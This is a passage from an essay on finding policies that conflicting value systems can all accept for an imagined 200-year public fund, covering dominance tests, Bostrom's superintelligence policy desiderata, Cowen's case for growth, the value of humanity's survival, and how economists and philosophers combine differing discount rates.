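All three rank clean water above the motorway, so the parliament can drop the motorway. In the language of decision theory, clean water dominates it. If S is the set of value systems, then

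A dominates B if every v in S ranks A above B

The parliament can apply this test without knowing how strongly anyone feels. The test also can't produce a cycle like the one Condorcet described, because if every view ranks A above B and B above C, every view ranks A above C.

But dominance often gives no answer. It does not rank clean water against the cathedral, because the traditionalists disagree with the others. If ten value systems each ranked pairs of options at random, they would all agree on only about one pair in 512. Real value systems agree more often than that, since most of them favor keeping people healthy and getting public money to its purpose, but each added view is another possible source of disagreement.

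Members may also agree on a policy only because they expect different things to happen. Two parties might both want a referendum on the charter in 2050 because each expects to win it. The parliament should check whether members would still agree if they all used the same forecast.

### Agreeing on which way to move

People who disagree about how much an aim matters may still agree that it should matter more, or less, when circumstances change. Bostrom and colleagues built a method on this idea. They assume that AI systems far more capable than people will arrive and make the world much richer, and ask how that should change the policies that people with very different politics support.

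They write X for the weight that a view now gives to some aim, such as economic equality, and Y for the new circumstances. The method looks for a simple function f that gives the weight the same view should adopt under Y:

X → f(X)

A change in circumstances might increase the weight everyone gives to equality by the same amount, so that socialists and conservatives both care more about it than before. It might also change what people mean by equality, if some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others become more serious. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for an arrow attached to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and the arrows show which way the new circumstances should push each of them.

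Bostrom and colleagues' main numerical example is a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would cost $304 trillion a year. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. For the basic income to cost 5 percent of output, the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times larger, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about 210 years at that pace. They expect advanced AI to shorten this considerably.

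Spending 5 percent of output today would give each person only about $530 a year. A voter who thinks the rich owe the poor very little could reasonably oppose that transfer, because it would cost a noticeable share of income and end little poverty. Bostrom and colleagues add that a generous basic income today would take a larger share of output and might lead many people to stop working. In a richer future, 5 percent of output would pay for a comfortable life for everyone. The case for the policy therefore gets stronger as the world gets richer, for anyone who gives the poor even a little weight.

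The same reasoning applies to foreign aid. If a poor state gives away 0.1 percent of its output, the effect is small. If a state became so rich that 0.1 percent could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life, it would matter enormously whether it gave 0.1 percent or nothing, but much less whether it gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

### The planner who cares a little about animals

Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and slightly about animals. While people are poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As they get richer, cheap meat matters less to them, and eventually she discourages factory farming.

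A simple model shows how much the planner's exact degree of concern for animals matters. Suppose a ban on factory farming would add $500 a year to each person's food bill, and the planner will accept the ban once that cost falls below a share s of average income, where s is higher the more she cares about animals.

| Share s | Income at which she bans factory farming |
|---|---|
| 2% | $25,000 |
| 0.2% | $250,000 |
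| 0.02% | $2.5 million |
| 0 | Never |

If average income starts at $25,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, the planner with s at 2 percent acts immediately, the next after about 116 years, and the third after about 233. All three eventually adopt the same policy, though two centuries is a long time for factory farming to go on harming animals. Only the planner who does not care about animals at all never acts. Bostrom and colleagues note that good meat substitutes could remove the conflict.

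They conclude that in a very rich world, making sure generosity is not zero matters more than raising its average level. They call this aim epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It covers satiable values, which limited resources can nearly satisfy, provided that people object to them only because of the resources they use. Preserving a dialect could qualify, but building a monument to a dictator would not, since many people would object even if it used no resources.

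This argument requires costs to fall as a share of income, and some do not. Sharing 5 percent of output equally always gives each person 5 percent of the average income. In the world with the $40,000 basic income, the average would be about $800,000. Someone who defines poverty as having too little to live on would be satisfied, but someone who objects to large gaps between people might find that world worse than today's. Bostrom and colleagues allow that f may change how people should think about equality, but in that case the two critics of poverty no longer reach the same conclusion.

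Risk can also change the weight that people should give to an aim. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would share the risk if someone built a dangerous system. Anyone who gives fairness some weight should want her to share in the benefits too, and more strongly as the danger grows. Similarly, if a mine's dam might burst, the fund's parliament could pay the villagers downstream for the risk before anything goes wrong.

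### Where the directional method stops working

A change in circumstances can give everyone a reason to act in a way that no one wants as a general policy. Bostrom and colleagues consider circumstances that give A and B more reason to harm each other, where the common pattern would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other". To exclude such cases, they accept a conclusion only if people would still want it when everyone followed it, a condition they call universalisability. For example, as the fund grows, each party has more reason to fill the fund's board with loyal members. A rule telling every party to try harder to do so would fail the condition, but a rule protecting the board from all of them could pass.

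Bostrom and colleagues also admit that the method depends on finding common patterns. If new circumstances affected every ideology differently, f would be only a "lookup table" with a separate entry for each view, and policymakers would have to argue for one view or work through them all separately. A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the paper, gave a hypothetical example. If one person thinks mostly about how much individuals can consume, and another about dignity and relationships, the same facts may matter to them in barely related ways. They could disagree about the basic income, because it would let people consume more but might weaken relationships that people form through work.

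Even a simple pattern, such as every party wanting to spend more as the country gets richer, may not settle a policy. Suppose one party wants to spend 2 percent of the fund's payout on the poorest citizens and another wants to spend 30 percent. The country gets richer, and each raises its figure by five points, to 7 and 35. If the charter currently sets this spending at 20 percent, the first party will still vote to cut it and the second to raise it. The only change is that both now agree on a minimum of 7 percent instead of 2.

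### Economic growth as a shared aim

The economist Cowen (2019) claims in *The Case for the Longer Term* that nearly everyone has reason to support economic growth. The essay summarises his book *Stubborn Attachments*, which recommends only two firm commitments, sustainable growth and absolute human rights. The rights limit what a government may do to pursue growth.

Cowen starts from the problem that most policies help some people and hurt others. He thinks outcomes are easy to compare when the difference in wealth is very large, because life in a much wealthier society is better for "virtually everyone". He would rather live in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, and in Denmark today than in Denmark in 1930. He concludes that governments should choose policies that lead to a much richer society.

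Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in wealth. A country that grows two percentage points faster each year will be three times richer after 55.5 years than it would otherwise have been. Cowen also calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's.

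This is nearly a dominance argument, because Cowen expects people with different values to favour growth for different reasons. Rich societies produce more art and give more people access to it. He thinks their workplaces tend to be kinder and more tolerant, and their citizens can travel and read more widely. He says that beyond a comfortable income, a utilitarian has only modest reasons to want more wealth, but someone who values creativity, discovery and beauty for their own sake has much stronger ones.

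Cowen's comparisons are better evidence for making poor countries rich than for making rich countries richer. Denmark and Burkina Faso also differ in much besides wealth, including their institutions. Cowen also acknowledges that progress may not last. If societies tend to fall back after they advance, faster growth now may not benefit people in 200 years.

Some critics accept growth but deny that it should come first. In one of the replies in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the sociologist Joshua Kim pointed out that even with growth below 2 percent, US output per person would rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. He asked why people should make their grandchildren richer still when they could spend more on community colleges and pay a $15 minimum wage now. Cowen answered that good spending on education also raises growth. That reduces the conflict, but the conflict remains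 for a wage rise or a pension that improves someone's life today and slows growth a little.

The philosopher Agnes Callard objected to how Cowen's book values lives. Cowen argues for spending less on the elderly, partly by comparing people to houses. Nobody should pay $1 million to repair a house they could rebuild for $500,000, and he suggests that the cost of adding a new life should likewise count for something. Callard replied that people, unlike houses, can't replace one another. Cowen said that without some way of comparing lives, nobody could rank social outcomes. Callard answered that a government can ask how much care it owes each person, much as she decided that she owes each student comments on an outline but not on a full draft. Someone who agrees with her can still want growth, but will refuse to neglect a patient with only a few years left in order to achieve it.

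Ecological views conflict more deeply with the case for economic growth. Cowen accepts that his book gives little guidance on weighing people's claims against nature's, and that growth may be bad for animals because people take their habitats and torment them on factory farms. Someone who values wild forests for their own sake may prefer a poorer country that still has them.

Cowen tries to include some of these concerns through a broader measure of wealth, Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, environmental sustainability and other goods that ordinary output figures leave out. Schwarz (2019), reviewing the book, quotes the definition as "the total amount of value produced over a certain time period". *The Elusive Common Good*, a review in the magazine Comment, objects that the concept keeps changing as Cowen adds to it, and the Cato Institute's review, *Stubborn Attachments*, says he leaves "sustainability"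 largely undefined. Both complaints point to the difficulty of deciding what to count. If Wealth Plus included everything that anyone values, nobody could oppose its growth, but the parliament would have to settle every dispute about values before measuring it.

The parliament could more easily support a narrower version of Cowen's proposal, limited to discoveries that let people get more of what they want from the same land, materials and animals, within the limits of human rights. Someone who loves forests has little reason to oppose a better vaccine or a crop that needs less land. This version leaves out much of what Cowen wanted, since a mine or a new suburb would no longer qualify merely because it raised output.

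### Survival as a shared aim

Growth can also conflict with safety. Eli Dourado, the third writer in the Cato Unbound discussion, imagined a bet with an even chance of tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilisation. The bet would raise expected wealth by 50 percent (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5), but he expected Cowen to refuse it. After ten such bets, expected wealth would be about 58 times its starting level, but civilisation would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. Milder conflicts are common. For example, Dourado's own suggestions for faster growth include looser safety standards for new technologies.

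A note in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reviews economic work on how growth affects safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them but extra years of life keep their value, so they should spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. One study concluded that this could make it best to slow growth. Another argued that faster growth might shorten the period in which people can build weapons capable of ending civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. They disagree about growth, but both imply that a richer society should give safety more weight.

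Bostrom's earlier work went further and put survival first. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper critical of his approach, he proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok for people acting out of impartial concern, which is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would be the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanent and drastic damage to its potential.

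Survival looks like an ideal shared aim, because people need to be alive to pursue almost anything else. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) collects several reasons philosophers have given for it. Some utilitarians want there to be as many happy lives as possible. Other people want later generations to finish projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people must not destroy the possibility of morally responsible life, because they are the only known beings capable of it. Torres calls these further-loss views, because they hold that extinction would be bad even apart from the suffering and deaths that caused it.

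The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third prevents all future generations from existing.

### Who disagrees about survival

Torres instead holds the equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children and the last generation lived out its life in comfort, nothing bad would have happened. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject seems to support Torres's conclusion in this case, since nobody alive would have a complaint.

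Person-affecting views count only what happens to people who already exist, or who will exist whatever the parliament does. People who hold them have every reason to avoid a catastrophe, but they may accept a surprisingly high risk of one in return for longer lives. Bostrom's 2026 paper works this out for advanced AI, which he thinks could cure ageing. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average without it. If their risk of death stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that building the AI kills everyone at once. Building it immediately raises life expectancy, compared with never building it, if

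(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. If the AI would extend lives to only 60 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. In versions of the model where waiting makes the AI safer, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years.

Bostrom presents the calculation as one way of looking at the problem and leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, finds this focus on the living very uncharacteristic, given Bostrom's earlier writing. In the paper's discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objects that people alive today also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. This objection suggests a way to bring many person-affecting views back into agreement. If a view counts what living people care about as well as how long they live,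 it gives some weight to humanity's survival without giving any to people who may never exist.

Suffering-focused views, which give priority to preventing misery, raise a harder problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes someone who thinks a happy world of a hundred billion people is about as good as the future can get, but a world of torment gets worse without limit as it grows. People might reach about 10^22 star systems, so suppose the best future counts as 1 and the worst as −10^22. Survival then has a negative expected value whenever the chance of the worst future is more than about one in 10^22.

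The paper presents this as a problem for theories that limit how good an outcome can be but not how bad. It does not recommend extinction, and over 200 years the fund will have little to do with distant stars. Still, someone who weighs suffering more heavily than happiness could doubt the value of survival without relying on such large numbers. One reply is that humanity should survive for now and decide later. However, Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, rates that option's value as "neither clearly positive, nor big".

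Antinatalists such as Benatar think it is wrong to have children. Some people go further and think it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, a position Torres calls pro-extinctionism. They would object to putting survival first, but as far as Torres can tell, the vast majority of them think it would be bad for extinction to cause suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Many explicitly rule out any method of extinction that would do either.

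Nearly all of these groups can accept that it would be bad for a catastrophe to cause mass suffering and kill people against their will. Torres calls this the consensus view. It supports efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, which are most of what the parliament could do to help humanity survive. It does not support paying people to have children so that humanity lasts longer, and it gives no special importance to the last 1 percent of people. Someone who cares only about minimising suffering and expects a dreadful future might still reject the consensus view, since even a violent end could prevent worse suffering.

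### Surviving under worse institutions

People who value survival highly can also disagree about whether to put it first. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make the world permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5 percent.

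The paper splits the effect of such a choice into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if people do avoid it, with x for the world government and b for the alternative. The change in expected value is

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

If a future without the world government is worth 100, this gives 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. Maxipok implies choosing the world government because it includes only the first term, the one point gained through survival. The world government would be the better choice only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 percent.

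Maxipok would be a better guide if almost every future were either wonderful or nearly worthless, because improving a future in which people survive would then achieve little. Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilisations might gradually approach the best course. The paper gives reasons to doubt this, including that rival groups may divide the world's resources and use them in very different ways. The argument is convincing enough that the parliament should not treat "survival first" as robust, even among members who care deeply about future people.

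### How the choice of views decides the result

Whether a conclusion is robust depends on which views the parliament includes. In the example of the $1 billion payout, clean water dominated the motorway under three value systems. It would no longer dominate if the members added a fourth that puts trade above everything else and ranks the motorway first. Adding a view can remove a robust conclusion but never create one. This gives people a reason to keep the set of views small when they like a conclusion and to look for another view when they dislike it.

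A view can block a conclusion however few people hold it. One person who wants the water to stay polluted has the same power to block the conclusion as a million voters. This protects small minorities, but it also means a parliament with every possible view would reach no conclusions.

Bostrom and colleagues try to stay fairly neutral between many moral views, ideologies and private interests that are common among "influential actors". That makes sense if the aim is to find policies that powerful people will adopt. But calling the result neutral would be misleading if the set omits views held by poor people or people in weak countries. The parliament faced the same problem when it decided who has standing.

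There is no neutral way to choose which value systems to include, but the parliament can make the choice harder to manipulate. It could fix the rule for inclusion before anyone knows the results. The rule might, for example, include every value system that at least 1 percent of citizens hold, along with any that a member will defend in public. The parliament should then publish each conclusion with a list of the views that reject it. Reporting that nine of ten views support a policy and the tenth objects because it harms wild animals is more honest than dropping the tenth view and announcing that everyone agrees. Members can also remove one view at a time and see what changes. If most of the disagreements disappear when they remove a single view, they need to debate that view.

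The list of options also needs care. If a group's members compare clean water only with a motorway, clean water looks like everyone's favourite, even if some of them would prefer a cathedral that wasn't on the list.

### Robust clauses for the fund

For the imagined fund, these methods support a short list of clauses:

| Clause | Why different views can accept it | Who may still object |
|---|---|---|
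| Independent auditors and published accounts | Stolen money serves none of their aims | People who want no public fund at all |
| No investments that clearly raise the risk of mass death | Even most pro-extinctionists oppose violent extinction | People who expect a risky technology to extend their lives |
| Research that gets more from the same land and materials | It serves many aims without using up more of nature | People who would rather spend the money on the poor now |
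| A small guaranteed share for cheap minority causes | Each cause costs the others very little | People who oppose a particular cause for reasons other than cost |

People who think nuclear deterrence prevents war and people who think it invites war can both vote for the ban on raising the risk of mass death and still disagree about whether it allows the fund to own shares in makers of nuclear weapons. That question recently divided Norway.

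The share for minority causes follows the reasoning about the planner and the animals. Suppose keeping the hill villages' dialect alive costs $10 million a year, or 1 percent of a $1 billion payout. If the fund reinvests two percentage points of its return each year, the payout will grow by 2 percent a year, and after 200 years the same $10 million will be only about 0.02 percent of it. But most of the cost would be teachers' pay, and if that also grew by 2 percent a year, the dialect would still take about 1 percent of the payout. The parliament should therefore guarantee minority causes a share of the payout, not a fixed sum.

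Refusing to invest in factory farms might not get cheaper relative to the payout as the fund grows, either. If the refusal lowers the fund's return by 0.05 percentage points, it costs $50 million a year when the fund holds $100 billion and $2.6 billion a year when it holds $5.2 trillion, which is 5 percent of the payout in both cases. Members who care only slightly about animals may still be more willing to accept the loss once everyone is rich.

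The payout rule fails the dominance test, because spending the whole return is better for early recipients and reinvesting most of it is better for later ones. Kim would probably prefer the higher early payouts and Cowen the faster growth, and both have reasons that other citizens share. The managers must pay out some amount in the first year, whether or not the parties agree.

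## Combining conflicting values: the discount rate

The parties disagree about how much the fund should pay out each year, but the managers need one figure. Governments have the same problem when they choose a social discount rate, so the rate is a good example of what happens when people turn conflicting values into a single number.

### The Ramsey rule

The best-known formula for the rate comes from work that the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

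rate = δ + η × g

Here δ (delta) is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly percentage by which a government gives less weight to people's well-being just because they live later. If δ is zero, a toothache in 2200 counts as much as one today. The variable g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

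Economists call η × g the wealth effect. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people in 200 years will be about 52 times richer than people today. An extra dollar will then do about 1/52 as much good as it does now if η is 1, and less than 1/2,700 as much if η is 2. A citizen who cares equally about every generation can therefore support a high discount rate, because she expects later people to need the money less.

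Growth is a forecast. δ is mostly an ethical judgement, though some people set it slightly above zero for the factual reason that humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. Economists can estimate η from people's own choices, but it also expresses how far a government should favour poorer generations over richer ones. Other economists skip the formula and use the return on safe investments such as government bonds.

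The parliament can also turn the rule round to get a payout. If the fund earns a return r, and the payout were people's whole income, the best payout for someone with a given δ and η would grow each year by

g = (r − δ) / η

The managers would reinvest that percentage and pay out the rest. With a return of 3 percent on $100 billion, four members would want the following:

| δ | η | Yearly growth of the payout | First payout |
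|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 0% | $3 billion |
| 1% | 1 | 2% | $1 billion |
| 0% | 1.5 | 2% | $1 billion |
| 0% | 2 | 1.5% | $1.5 billion |

Two of these members agree on $1 billion, although only one gives later well-being less weight. The member with η at 2 gives every generation equal weight but still wants to pay out more now than the member who discounts well-being by 1 percent a year, because she minds more that the early recipients are poorer. Real citizens have other income, so these figures are only a rough guide to the fund.

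### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked economists about each part of the formula separately. They wrote to 627 scholars who had published on discounting since 2000, nearly all in leading economics journals. In 2014, 197 sent usable replies, 185 of which included numbers. The main question was which rate an international organisation should use for public projects that affect later generations, leaving aside the risks of any particular project.

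The answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent. The economists also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. For 77 percent of them, that range included 2 percent, more than for any other rate. Nicholas Stern's rate of 1.4 percent fell within the range for 58 percent of them, and William Nordhaus's 4.5 percent for 31 percent.

The economists' answers differed partly because their values did. The most common answer for δ was zero, but the median was 0.5 percent and the highest was 8 percent. Economists who would base the rate only on market returns recommended rates about two percentage points higher than those who would base it only on justice towards future generations. Eighty percent of respondents thought both should count.

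Few of the economists seem to have used the Ramsey rule to get their recommended rate. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own figures into the formula, the result matched the recommended rate in only 36 cases and was on average 1.2 percentage points higher. Many economists said they had recommended a lower rate because growth is uncertain or because nature will become scarcer and so more valuable. But the standard correction for uncertain growth is small, and at ordinary levels of uncertainty it could explain only seven of the answers.

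The survey also counted the views of a narrow group. Of the respondents whose details Drupp and colleagues could find, 167 were men and 16 were women, and only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. Respondents in Europe recommended an average rate of 1.9 percent and those elsewhere 2.6 percent, so a different mix of countries might have produced a different average.

Nesje and colleagues later sent the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting, and 29 replied.

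| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 197 | 29 |
| People who gave any numbers | 185 | 15 |
| Median δ | 0.5% | 0% |
| Median η | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Median weight on justice rather than market returns | 70% | 80% |
| Median recommended rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Of the philosophers who gave numbers, all but one were comfortable with 2 percent. Only about half gave any, so the finding rests on at most 14 people. Some of the others may have left the numbers blank because they rejected the method. One respondent wanted to replace discount rates with a "sustainability index", and another thought politicians should settle the rate through debate.

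Those who accepted a rate also differed in their reasons. Economists mostly suggested technical improvements to the formula, while philosophers were more likely to invoke rights and duties. One philosopher would set η at 0 for wrongful harms such as climate change and at 1.5 for everything else, so that nobody could excuse a harm by pointing out that the victims will be rich. Another cited the Confucian idea of "differentiated love" to justify a positive δ that falls to zero over a few generations.

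Such differences can cancel out. Nesje and colleagues put each group's median values into a standard model of the economy and the climate. The philosophers' lower δ increased the recommended amount of climate action, while their higher η reduced it, and the model produced warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century with either group's values. The journal version, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Groom, 2023), warns that the apparent agreement hides important differences over ethics.

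### Medians, ranges and averages

Drupp and colleagues found no accepted theory of how to combine the experts' answers, and recommended 2 percent because it was both the median and the rate that most people could accept. A median has the advantage that nobody can move it far by exaggerating. If 99 members of a committee want 3 percent and one wants 0, the median is 3 percent, even if the last member asks for minus 50 instead.

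One fault of the median is that it ignores how far away the minority is. The result also depends on when the committee takes the median. The economists' median values for δ, η and g give a rate of 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1 percent. But if the committee first calculates a rate for each economist, the median rate is 3 percent. Over 200 years, that choice changes the present value of a harm by a factor of nearly six.

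Looking for overlap between acceptable ranges suits a group that wants a compromise, because it shows what people could accept as well as what they prefer. No single rate was acceptable to all the economists, since some people's minimum was above other people's maximum. The closest was 2 percent, which 23 percent of them would not have been comfortable recommending. Drupp and colleagues also report that 92 percent had a range that overlapped with the interval from 1 to 3 percent. That is weaker agreement, since it includes both someone who accepts only 1 percent and someone who accepts only 3 percent. In a parliament, looking for overlap would also reward members who pretend to be inflexible.

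The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a different method in 2001. He averaged people's discount factors, meaning the fraction of a future dollar's value that remains after discounting. Suppose half the parliament wants a rate of 1 percent and half wants 5 percent. With equal weights, the average factor for a harm in t years is

½ × 1/1.01^t + ½ × 1/1.05^t

For a harm of $1 million, this gives the following values:

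| Years until the harm | Value at 1% | Value at 5% | Average value | Single rate with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $952,000 | $971,000 | 3.0% |
| 10 | $905,000 | $614,000 | $760,000 | 2.8% |
| 100 | $370,000 | $7,600 | $189,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $137,000 | $58 | $68,000 | 1.4% |

The effective rate starts near 3 percent, the midpoint, and falls towards 1 percent as the harm moves further away. After 100 years, the members who want 5 percent assign the harm almost no value, so 98 percent of the combined value comes from the members who want 1 percent. Averaging the rates instead would have kept the rate at 3 percent and valued the harm in 200 years at $2,700, about a twenty-fifth of what this method gives.

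Whether this is fair depends on what the members disagree about. If they share the same ethics but do not know whether safe investments will earn 1 or 5 percent, averaging the factors reasonably allows for both possibilities, and the weights are probabilities. If they disagree about ethics, the weights determine how much influence each view gets. Equal weights give the more patient view nearly all the influence over the distant future, though they sound neutral. In the committee of 100, the one member who wants a zero rate would raise the value of a million-dollar harm in 200 years from $2,700 to $12,700. Drupp and colleagues note that Weitzman's equal weights have been controversial for this kind of reason.

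Self-doubt can have a similar effect. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) describes a model in which people think there is a small chance that their discount rate is wrong. Over long periods, the rate they use tends towards the lowest one they would have used if they had been sure of themselves.

### Why averages lead to broken plans

A falling discount rate causes trouble once time passes. Jackson and Yariv (2011) illustrate this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with a household made up of Constantine and Patience. Each day of delay reduces a benefit to 50 percent of its value for Constantine and to 80 percent for Patience. They choose whichever option has the higher combined value.

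If they can have 10 units of benefit today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 19.5. If both benefits are delayed by a day, the 10 units are worth 10 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 13 and the 15 units are worth 15 × (0.64 + 0.25) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When tomorrow comes, they face the original choice and take the 10. They break their plan even though neither person's preferences have changed and each would keep to a plan when deciding alone.

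The divided parliament would do the same. Suppose it must decide now whether the fund should pay $100 million for a project in year 100 or $120 million for a larger one in year 110. Using the average factors, it prefers to wait, because the $120 million has a present value of $20.4 million and the $100 million has one of $18.9 million. But if a parliament with the same two halves votes again in year 100, the later payment will be ten years away and worth only $91 million to it, so it will spend the $100 million at once instead of waiting as the first parliament planned.

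Jackson and Yariv proved that if a group's members discount at different constant rates, any collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences and does not copy one member's ranking will be inconsistent over time. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a company that sets dividends for shareholders with different discount rates.

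A fixed rate of 3 percent looks like a way out, because a parliament that always used it would never reverse a plan. But it can overrule everybody. Take a project that brings in $9 million now, costs $100 million in 50 years and brings in $150 million in 100 years:

| Discount rate | Net present value |
|---|---|
| 1% | +$3.7 million |
| 5% | +$1.4 million |
| 3% | −$6.0 million |

Both halves of the parliament want this project, the patient half mainly for the money in 100 years and the impatient half for the money now. The project still fails at the compromise rate of 3 percent, which is high enough to make the final payment count for little but too low to do the same to the cost in the middle.

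Voting directly on plans doesn't help either. Jackson and Yariv show that Condorcet's paradox can arise unless the choice of plans is severely restricted. Without that restriction, the group can't count on the member with the median discount rate to decide every vote and so keep its decisions consistent.

### Can a group keep to its plans?

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that Jackson and Yariv had conflated two properties. A group is time consistent if it still wants to follow its plan when the time comes, and time invariant if its ranking of future plans doesn't depend on the date. Jackson and Yariv had assumed that a group must be time invariant. Without that assumption, a group whose members have different discount rates can keep to its plans.

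To do so, it has to change the weight it gives to each member over time. If a member starts with weight w and each year of delay reduces a benefit to a fraction β of its value for that member, then after τ years the weight must be proportional to

w × β^τ

Constantine and Patience start with equal weights. After a day, his weight has to fall to 0.5 for every 0.8 of hers so that they still wait for the 15 units, as they planned. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also finds that changing the weights over time makes consistent decisions possible.

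Millner and Heal defend the changing weights with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner splits it equally between Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half. A planner who ignored the past would take money from Bertha and give it to Ada because Ada has less. Most people would think that unfair, since Ada has already had her share. Her lower weight at 70 reflects what she consumed in her sixties.

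The story works because the same two people are present throughout. The fund is closer to Millner and Heal's other example, a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Each generation decides how much to extract based on how much its own members care about later generations. The impatient citizens of year 100 did not enjoy the early payouts, so they have no reason to accept a lower weight because of them. In the divided parliament, the influence of the half that wants a 5 percent discount rate would have to fall from 50 percent to 2 percent over a century. Millner and Heal accept that generations more plausibly act like a group that weighs its members afresh each time it decides.

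They also describe a consistent method for the oil country. It adds up the lifetime well-being of everyone, whenever they are born, with fixed weights that do not depend on anyone's opinion about how much the living owe their descendants. That may be the right thing to do, but it applies a theory instead of combining people's values.

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which people chose payments for other people whose discount rates differed. Three quarters of these planners favoured the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent. Millner and Heal object that the planners made each choice only once, so the experiment could not show whether they would have stuck to a plan. This criticism is fair, but it does not affect the proof.

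There is a partial solution for decisions about when a single benefit will arrive. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) suggests averaging dates instead of discount factors. Suppose a new vaccine is equally likely to arrive now or in 100 years. Someone who discounts at 1 percent would consider this as good as a vaccine certain to arrive in 38 years, and someone who discounts at 5 percent would say 14 years. The group can treat the vaccine as arriving in 26 years, the average. Delaying everything by a decade adds ten years to every date, so the group's ranking does not change. This would help with some of the fund's research projects but not with its payout rule, because the payouts are a long stream of different amounts.

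### Agreement for the wrong reasons

The strongest general argument for adding up people's values is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that society ranks prospects in the same way and that it respects unanimous preferences. Society's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

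W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The theorem favours averages over medians, because a median is not a weighted sum. It doesn't specify the weights, so the parliament can't use it to decide how much each party's view should count. It also assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to events.

That assumption matters a great deal because a group whose members differ in both their tastes and the probabilities they assign to events generally cannot respect every unanimous preference and also take everyone's tastes into account. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) review work on this problem, including papers by the economist Philippe Mongin, in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. The conflict arises from spurious unanimity, where people support the same option only because their disagreements about facts and about values cancel out.

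The two parties that both want a referendum because each expects to win are a simple case. A bet between regions shows what can go wrong. Suppose a clause in the charter moves $100 million from the hill districts to the cities if the hills lose population by 2050, and the same sum the other way if they gain. Running the scheme costs each side $10 million. The cities are 80 percent sure that the hills will shrink, and the hills are 80 percent sure that they will grow. Each side therefore expects to gain

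0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = $50 million

Both sides vote for the clause. Whatever happens to the population, one side will gain $90 million and the other will lose $110 million, so their combined loss is certain to be $20 million. A parliament that respected this unanimous vote would be relying on a mistake, because the two sides cannot both be right about the odds. An incompletely theorised agreement need not involve such a mistake, since people with different reasons for supporting a rule can still share a forecast.

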